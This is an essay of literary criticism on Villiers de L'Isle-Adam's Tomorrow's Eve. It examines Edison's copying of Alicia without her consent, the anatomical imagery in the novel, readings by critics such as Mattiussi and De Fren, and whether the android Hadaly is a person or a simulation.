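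The best counterexample is in Edison's own story. When Edward Anderson comes home from his first night with Evelyn Habal, his wife sees the truth in his face, sends the servants away, and forgives him on condition that his first lie be his last. Edison praises the justice, clear-sightedness and dignity of her reproach. Mrs Anderson later becomes Sowana. If she is behind Hadaly's replies, then the android Edison proposes as a replacement for a woman's mind has depended on a woman's mind from the start.

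### What Edison takes from Alicia

Ewald raises the question of Alicia's consent in Book II, chapter 6. He says she would never agree and that he would now hesitate to ask her. Edison replies that this is his affair, and that the work would be incomplete, even absurd, unless he did it without her knowledge. In chapter 8, Ewald asks how Edison will get her to take part. Edison describes a dozen sittings, with a large clay figure as a decoy. Dressmakers, glovers, corset-makers and bootmakers will duplicate her whole wardrobe, so that the double can wear Alicia's clothes without her noticing. If persuasion fails, he is ready to use hypnotic suggestion, though he doubts he will need it. He tells Ewald, "I am going to rob her of her own presence," and repeatedly asks him whether he accepts.

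Rosi links the sittings to the old theme, in stories about artists, of the portrait that drains its model, and calls the copying a symbolic theft of Alicia's image. The theft is also fairly literal, since Edison takes her face, walk, voice and the exact form of her body and gives them to a man she believes is her lover, for use after he has left her.

De Fren (2009) shows in *The Anatomical Gaze in Tomorrow's Eve* that the female body is dissected throughout the novel. Edison takes Hadaly apart on a table, Alicia is described as a poetic list of beauties, and Edison dismantles the dead Evelyn Habal on film. De Fren traces this imagery to Renaissance anatomy theatres and to the anatomist Andreas Vesalius, whom Edison invokes as he lays Hadaly down.

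Edison also applies a double standard in the dissections, treating a machine as more than the sum of its parts but refusing to see a woman that way. He insists that Hadaly's parts are not the person and that it would be foolish to judge her by her wires. With Evelyn Habal, he empties a drawer of cosmetics and old corsets and asks whether these are not her true bones. The most damaging criticism of his case for treating Hadaly as a person is that, at this point, it depends on refusing to treat Evelyn and Alicia as people.

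### Is Villiers mocking him?

These are Edison's opinions, and there is some reason to think Villiers de L'Isle-Adam is laughing at him. The magazine Strange Horizons describes Villiers as a Catholic reactionary who disdained materialism and reason, and such a writer is unlikely to have treated an American engineer as an authority. The chapter about the rings and the chemical food is called "Ambiguous jokes". The one about women's *conscience* is called "Così fan tutte", after Mozart's opera, in which two men rig a test of their fiancées' fidelity and are shocked by the result. Edison breaks off that speech by remarking that many living women would find it impertinent, and that luckily he and Ewald are alone.

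The mockery defence probably works for Edison's logic and science, but much less well for his view of women, because the narrator shares it. In Book V, chapter 4, the narrator interrupts the anatomy lesson to tell the reader what the two men are really saying to the First Cause. They complain that the companion God once sent to man has become a mere likeness of the promised sister and a plaything of the senses. The narrator reports this as a cry of despair and gives no sign that he is joking. Alicia gets no redress in the plot either, and dies unmourned by her lover.

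Mattiussi, in *L'Ève future de Villiers de l'Isle-Adam*, admits that the novel keeps returning to old macho themes, but finds it deeply ambiguous because a woman, Sowana, finally brings Edison's figure to life. Her role does complicate the novel's macho themes, though it improves the portrayal of Sowana more than that of Alicia.

### Work of art or simulation

In Mattiussi's reading, Edison represents the artist, and the book is not chiefly about a thinking machine. Edison finds ordinary life to be bad theatre, full of people reciting parts with nothing behind them, and replaces it with a nobler kind. Hadaly is his finished work, so it hardly matters whether she thinks, any more than it matters whether a statue does. The narrator's paraphrase in Book V gives this reading some support, because all the two men hope to fix there is "the mirage, nothing but the mirage, alas!"

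But one of Villiers's stories, which Mattiussi discusses at length, shows how much this reading depends on Sowana. In "Le désir d'être un Homme" ("The Desire to Be a Man"), an old actor realises that he has spent nearly half a century performing other people's passions and has never felt any. He decides to feel real remorse, so he sets a fire that kills about a hundred people, then retires to a lighthouse and waits for the guilt to come. He adopts the poses of remorse but feels nothing, and he dies still calling for ghosts, without understanding that he is one himself.

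Villiers could evidently imagine someone who behaved in every way like a man with feelings but felt nothing, and he did not admire the result. An android made only of cylinders and phonographs would be in the same position as the actor. Mattiussi answers that Hadaly's theatre differs from the actor's because Sowana's soul inhabits it.

Without that soul, Hadaly is better called a simulation, since she has the speech and manners of a person but may have no inner life. Edison's own phrase, in Book II, chapter 9, is "a dazzling similitude". Rosi similarly argues that electricity can give Hadaly only a fictitious soul and that anything more has to come from the spirit that enters her. Edison blurs the difference between simulating a person and being one when he calls Hadaly a marvellous actress, who plays several kinds of women with a surer talent than Alicia's. An actress is still a person when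 she is not acting, but nothing Edison shows Ewald on the table could be that person.

### "This young man has just accepted it for you"

The question of Hadaly's standing as a person comes up as soon as she appears, in Book II, chapter 3. Edison summons her to live, politely adding "if you like," but when she demurs he answers that Ewald has just accepted life on her behalf. She bows and submits to Ewald's will. Then Edison projects Alicia's picture on a screen to show her the form she will take. "So beautiful! And to force me to live!" she says to herself, and with a deep sigh she gives in.

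If nobody is speaking, there was no point in asking her. If the voice is Sowana's, a woman is objecting and Edison overrules her. If Hadaly is the person he sometimes says she is, he has asked for her consent, failed to get it and gone ahead anyway. His plans for her journey are no more respectful. She will travel in an ebony coffin that he calls her prison, and Ewald's coat of arms on the lid will "consecrate this captivity". Edison still has the coffin ready in three weeks, though "captivity" is an odd word for storing a machine.
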